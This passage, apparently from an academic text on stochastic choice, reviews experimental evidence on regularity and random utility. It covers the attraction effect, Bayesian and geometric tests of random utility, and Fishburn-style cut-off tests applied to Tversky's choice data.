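Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, used no bonus. His 138 subjects made selections from 50 menus of gift cards, and one menu later determined their reward. Subjects who had selected everything on that menu received a random item from it. The others chose from it again, and lost some cash if they took something they had not selected before. When a menu had two items, subjects selected both 16 per cent of the time. For 100 of the 138 subjects, discarding at most 15 choices made the rest consistent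 with maximising a complete preference. Each of 10,000 simulated subjects who selected at random needed at least 25 discards. Of the 100 real subjects, 83 per cent had at least one tie in their preferences.

The incentives in this design work best for pairs. A subject who selects both options in a pair accepts one of them at random, which is unattractive unless the two are equally good. In a menu of three, a subject can select her favourite and one inferior card, then take the favourite later and lose nothing. Subjects selected two cards from three 47 per cent of the time, and some of these apparent ties may have been a way of postponing the decision.

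## Evidence from menus of three or more

In 1963, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak found that people's choices among gambles satisfied regularity, even though the odds of choosing one gamble over another changed from menu to menu. In 1977, Luce called regularity the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto found violations by adding products that almost nobody chose (*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*).

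### The attraction effect

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose within six product categories, including cars, beers and lotteries. Each option was described by two attributes. In one example, the first beer costs 80 cents less than the second but scores 20 points lower on quality, so neither is better in both respects. The decoy is a third beer that is worse than the first in at least one respect and better in neither, such as one with the same price and a quality score 10 points lower. The second beer doesn't dominate the decoy, because the decoy costs less. The first beer, which does dominate it, is called the *target*, and the second is called the *competitor*.

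The share of students choosing Car A rose from 44 per cent when only two cars were on offer to 66 per cent when the menu also included a decoy that Car A dominated. Such a rise would violate regularity, and therefore random utility. Differences in taste cannot explain it, since any mixture of people who each satisfy regularity also satisfies it. However, the figures come from matched groups of students, so part of the gap may be sampling error.

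Huber and colleagues suggest several mechanisms. A very poor beer widens the range of quality on offer, which may make the competitor's 20-point lead look smaller. Someone who compares the beers two at a time and counts wins will give the target an extra win. Choosing the target over the decoy takes little thought, which may appeal to someone who finds the target and the competitor hard to compare. This last mechanism is compatible with consistent preferences, as with the New York traveller who sees the cheaper Paris trip as a bargain.

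Suppose one person chose between the cars with these probabilities, never chose the decoy when Car A was available, and chose Car B over the decoy at least half the time. Car B's relative probability would be 1 in both pairs that include it, but 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52, on the full menu. The Condorcet condition would fail for every λ above 0.52, and the index would be 0.52. For lower values of λ, a ranking that puts Car A above the decoy and neither car above the other would explain the choices.

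Under the same assumptions about the decoy, an attraction effect of any size lowers an individual's index. It either raises the target's relative probability, which violates the Chernoff condition at some λ, or lowers the competitor's, which violates the Condorcet condition. The customer who chose soup more often when fresh pasta was available also violated regularity, but her index stayed at 1.

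Two weeks later, 93 of the students repeated the task without the decoys, making 558 choices. Leaving out the few cases in which a student had originally taken the decoy, 109 choices changed, 63 per cent of them in the direction the effect predicts. The target's share was 56 per cent with a decoy and 53 per cent without. Huber and colleagues attribute this smaller difference to students repeating their earlier answers. About 40 changes went the other way, so there was also considerable ordinary inconsistency. Each student made each choice only once with the decoy and once without, too few times to estimate any one student's choice probabilities.

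### Attempts to reproduce it

Consumer researchers later reported dozens of attraction effects. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argue that the effect may be confined to artificial descriptions that give a number for every attribute, such as a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. The effect typically did not appear when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) report 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes. Only 11 of the attempts gave reliable results.

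Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replies that these failures are unsurprising, because a decoy has little influence if people care much more about something else or do not notice that one option dominates another. He argues that properly designed studies often find the effect, particularly when price is one of the attributes. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) reports no effect in choices among lotteries, and suggests that the dominance was harder to see because each lottery had three possible outcomes.

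Simonson's point explains why the effect is often absent, but it also limits the effect to fairly special conditions. Regularity fails as a universal law if even one kind of menu reliably produces a rise. It may still be a good approximation where people rarely meet an obviously inferior version of one of their options.

### Group shares and one person's probabilities

If a group's true choice probabilities violate regularity or random utility, at least one member's must violate the same condition. Group data may have other features that no member's choices have, as in an example from Si that weights two people equally. The last column gives the index from the Fishburn cut-offs.

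| | x over y | x over z | y over z | x, y and z from all three | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Second person | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.55, 0.325, 0.125 | 0.28 |

On average, y is more popular than x when only those two are available, but x is more popular than y on the full menu. Neither person shows this reversal, since the first always favours y over x and the second always favours x over y. Si also presents the rise in x's average share from 0.45 to 0.55 as a result of combining different tastes. But each person's probability of choosing x rises by 0.1, so averaging did not create the violation of regularity.

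The average has a lower index than either person, and in other cases can have a higher one. The index of a group's shares is therefore little evidence about its members. A group can satisfy regularity even when its members violate it, as with the diners who switched between chicken and steak.

### Testing one person on every menu

A full test of random utility for one person requires repeated choices from every menu. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2020), 141 people chose among five lotteries like Tversky's, with updated prizes. They faced each of the 26 menus of two or more lotteries six times, and the experimenters then paid out one of their chosen lotteries, selected at random.

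Six choices per menu are too few to estimate the probabilities precisely, so McCausland and colleagues use a Bayesian method. They start with a prior distribution over all possible random choice functions, under which random utility has a probability of about 0.06, and update it with a person's choices. The Bayes factor is the updated probability of random utility divided by the prior one. Since no probability can exceed 1, the factor cannot exceed 1/0.06, or about 17, however much data there is. McCausland and Marley point out in *Prior distributions for random choice structures* (2013) that a restrictive condition can therefore gain more support than a lenient one. Evidence against a condition has no such limit.

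The table gives natural logarithms, so a positive number favours random utility and the maximum is about 2.8.

| Log Bayes factor for random utility | People |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | 22 |
| 0 to 1 | 93 |
| −1 to 0 | 17 |
| −3 to −1 | 5 |
| below −4 | 4 |

The evidence against random utility is strong for four people. For the other 137, the evidence for or against it is at most moderate. Even a log Bayes factor of 1.25 raises the probability of random utility only from 0.06 to about 0.21. The case for random utility comes from combining everyone's data, because 115 of the 141 people have a positive log Bayes factor. McCausland and colleagues conclude that a large majority of people satisfy random utility, plausibly between 80 and 96 per cent.

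This conclusion may be too precise. McCausland and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to distinguish people who satisfy random utility exactly from people whose choices in different menus are merely related in a similar way. The data provide almost no evidence about the conditions that random utility adds to regularity. Under the prior, about 73 per cent of the random choice functions that satisfy regularity also satisfy random utility, and the observed choices barely change this figure.

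The result is consistent with the attraction effect. In Tversky's gambles a better chance of winning always comes with a smaller prize, so no gamble dominates another and no menu contains a decoy. The experiment shows that most people's choices give little sign of violating regularity when the options involve real trade-offs, even with gambles that Tversky designed to provoke inconsistency.

### Testing groups on every menu

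In *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice* (McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober, 2024), 1,042 Canadian adults made choices in 32 areas, including pizzas, films, travel and phone plans. Each area had five options, which form 26 menus of two or more, and about 40 people saw each menu. Each person saw at most one menu per area, so earlier choices among the same options could not influence later ones.

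In most of the 32 areas, the evidence either slightly favoured regularity and random utility or was close to neutral. The combined evidence supports both conditions more strongly. The data were informative enough to reject other conditions, including the multiplicative inequality, which follows from random utility when the utilities of different options vary independently. This inequality requires an option's probability of being chosen from the union of two menus to be at least the product of its probabilities of being chosen from each. The data strongly reject it in three areas, including judgements of which city lies furthest north.

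Some areas, such as beer, cars and restaurants, included options meant to produce attraction or similar effects. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober left a separate analysis of these effects for later work. With 40 people per menu, even a rise from 44 to 66 per cent would be only about two standard errors, so a single attraction effect of the size found in 1982 would be fairly easy to miss.

### Kitamura and Stoye's test

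Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye published a different test of random utility in 2018, intended for data on groups such as consumers facing different prices. It does not need a prior distribution or data on every menu.

The test relies on a geometric description in Stoye's *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2019), which treats the choice probabilities for all the recorded menus as the coordinates of a point. Each rational type of person, who always follows the same ranking, corresponds to a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. If a population satisfies random utility, its choice probabilities are a weighted average of these points, so they lie in the solid shape whose corners are these points. The test measures how far the observed shares are from this shape.

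The three cars can be ranked in six ways, but these rankings produce only four patterns of choice from the two car menus. A buyer may choose A from both menus, B from both, or the decoy from the full menu and either A or B from the pair. If nobody chose the decoy and distance is the sum of squared differences between shares, the nearest mixture has 53 per cent choosing A from both menus, 40 per cent choosing B from both, and 6 per cent choosing the decoy from the full menu and B from the pair (figures are rounded). Car A then has a share of 53 per cent in both menus, instead of 44 and 66. The 6 per cent prefer a car that is plainly worse than Car A, which is possible because random utility allows any ranking, regardless of dominance.

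Sampling error alone can put the observed shares outside the shape. To judge whether their distance from it is too large for sampling error to explain, the analyst simulates many samples from a population that satisfies random utility and computes the distance for each. If few of the simulated distances are as large as the observed one, the test rejects random utility.

Computation is difficult because the shape can have millions of corners with ten options, and each simulated sample requires another search for the nearest mixture. An analyst could instead describe the shape by the inequalities that define its faces. With data on every menu, these are the Block–Marschak conditions. When menus are missing, Stoye notes that deriving the faces from the corners is in general computationally prohibitive. Turansick (2025), in *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility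 models*, attributes much of the computational burden to using corners instead of faces, and proposes an equivalent test.

### Tversky's triples

Balakrishnan and colleagues apply Fishburn's cut-offs, which neither of these methods uses, to menus of three options from an experiment that Tversky published in 1972. Eight people judged which pattern had the most dots and which college applicant was the most promising, and chose the lottery they preferred. They chose from each three-option menu 30 times and from each pair 20 times, over 12 sessions. Tversky reported their choices from the full menu and from two of its three pairs.

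With pairs, a binomial test decides whether a rarely chosen option still counts. With three options, the favourite's probability is uncertain too, so Balakrishnan and colleagues compare x with the most frequent of the other options. They calculate

(number of times the person chose x) − λ × (number of times they chose the most frequent other option),

and drop x if the result is lower than chance would plausibly produce when x's true probability is exactly λ times that of the strongest alternative. Since nobody knows the true probabilities of the alternatives, the calculation uses their observed shares, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

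At λ = 0.6, two of the eight subjects violate WARP for dots, two for applicants and one, the first subject, for lotteries. Three subjects, or 37.5 per cent, violate it at least once.

| On offer | x | y | z | Kept at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and z | 7 | – | 13 | both |
| y and z | – | 10 | 10 | both |
| All three | 2 | 13 | 15 | y, z |

For x on the full menu, the result is 2 − 0.6 × 15 = −7. If x were exactly 0.6 times as likely as z, the rescaled probabilities of x, y and z would be about 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41, and a result of −7 or lower would have a probability of about 0.024. This is below 0.05, so the test drops x. It keeps y and z. WARP then requires the test to keep only z on the menu of x and z, but it keeps x too.

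These choices do not show that this person is irrational. The recorded frequencies satisfy regularity, since no lottery is chosen a larger share of the time from the full menu than from a recorded pair that contains it. With three options, regularity is enough for random utility, so a mixture of rankings fits the data if the probabilities in the missing pair fall within a suitable range. An incomplete ranking may also fit the inferred sets, if the person strictly prefers y to x and cannot rank z against either. This is the New York traveller's pattern, with y as discounted Paris, x as full-price Paris and z as Rome.

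Choices from the missing pair, x and y, would settle whether this explanation works. At λ = 0.6, the binomial test drops x from that pair if the person chose it at most three times in 20, and the sets then fit the incomplete ranking. If the person chose x more often and the test kept both lotteries, the Condorcet condition would fail, because x would be worth choosing from both its pairs but not from the full menu.

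The violation also depends on the allowance for sampling error. In the pair with z, x has a relative frequency of 7/13, about 0.54. If the recorded frequencies were the exact probabilities, a cut-off of 0.6 would drop x from both this pair and the full menu. The recorded sets would then satisfy WARP, with y and z tied above x. The test keeps x in the pair only because 20 choices are too few to rule out a true relative probability of 0.6. So the violation may come from unequal evidence in the two menus rather than from inconsistent preferences.

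### The whole Fishburn family on larger menus

Balakrishnan and colleagues tried several values of λ on the triples, but they present the exercise as an illustration and give detailed results only for 0.6. Ok and Tserenjigmid calculated whole failure sets using data from pairs. Nobody appears to have published failure sets for real people choosing from larger menus, so it is still unknown how often people violate the Chernoff and Condorcet conditions across the full range of λ.

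The missing pair shows how much such data could matter. If we treat the first subject's frequencies as exact, their index would be about 0.82 if they had chosen x over y three times in 20, and about 0.46 if they had done so ten times.

The 141 people who chose from all 26 menus of lotteries would suit this analysis, but six choices per menu are too few for the binomial test on pairs to distinguish one λ from another. Twenty choices per menu would require 520 choices from each person, which is feasible over several sessions if the experimenter can keep people from answering from memory.
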